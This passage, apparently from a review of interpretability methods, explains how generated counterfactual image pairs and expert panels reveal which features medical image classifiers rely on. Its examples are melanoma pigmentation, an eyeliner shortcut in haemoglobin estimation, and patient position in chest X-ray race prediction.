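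Each generator made two versions of a photograph, one that the classifier scored as more benign and one that it scored as more malignant. The researchers removed pairs with visible artefacts and pairs in which the classifier did not give the intended answers. Two dermatologists then independently reviewed thousands of images in random order, under blinded conditions. For each pair, they said which version looked more like melanoma and listed the attributes that differed. Because they compared two generated versions, a fault that the generator adds to every image would appear in both.

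Darker pigmentation was the most frequent difference for all five classifiers, and it usually shifted their output toward malignant, as it would a dermatologist's judgement. The classifiers also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the image, which may be shortcuts. Rahman and colleagues used different classifiers and a different generator, and their results agree on pigmentation and colour. Both groups used images from the same public archive, so their results are not fully independent. Rahman and colleagues note that no dermatologist has examined their edited images.

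Expert review does not remove the generator's influence. If a generator changes colour balance whenever it darkens a lesion, the colour change will appear in every pair of images where the lesion is darkened. DeGrave and colleagues say that how often dermatologists record an attribute depends partly on the generator's biases and on what the dermatologists are able to notice. They may therefore miss a faint change that has a large effect on the classifier.

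Experts from outside medicine can also help. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a study in which a panel of clinicians and social scientists reviewed StylEx edits for eight prediction tasks, some of which had a known answer. For cataracts, the edits showed the spoke-like opacities that doctors look for.

Another classifier estimated haemoglobin, a blood measurement, from photographs of the eye. In the edited images, thicker eyeliner lowered its estimate. Eyeliner cannot affect the blood, but women wear it more often and tend to have lower haemoglobin, so the classifier had probably learned a shortcut. A researcher could easily test the eyeliner's effect with staged photographs of the same people with and without it, taken a few minutes apart so that their haemoglobin would be practically unchanged.

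The panel also reviewed a classifier that predicts a patient's race from a chest X-ray. The edits moved the collarbones, whose apparent position depends on whether the patient stands or lies in bed for the X-ray. The researchers checked the records of the real images and found that the racial mix differed between the two positions, in the direction expected from the edits. This explains how the classifier could have learned the association, but not how much it relies on it. A researcher could check this by testing the classifier only on standing patients. If its accuracy fell to chance, position would account for the whole result, and if it stayed high, the classifier must also use something else.
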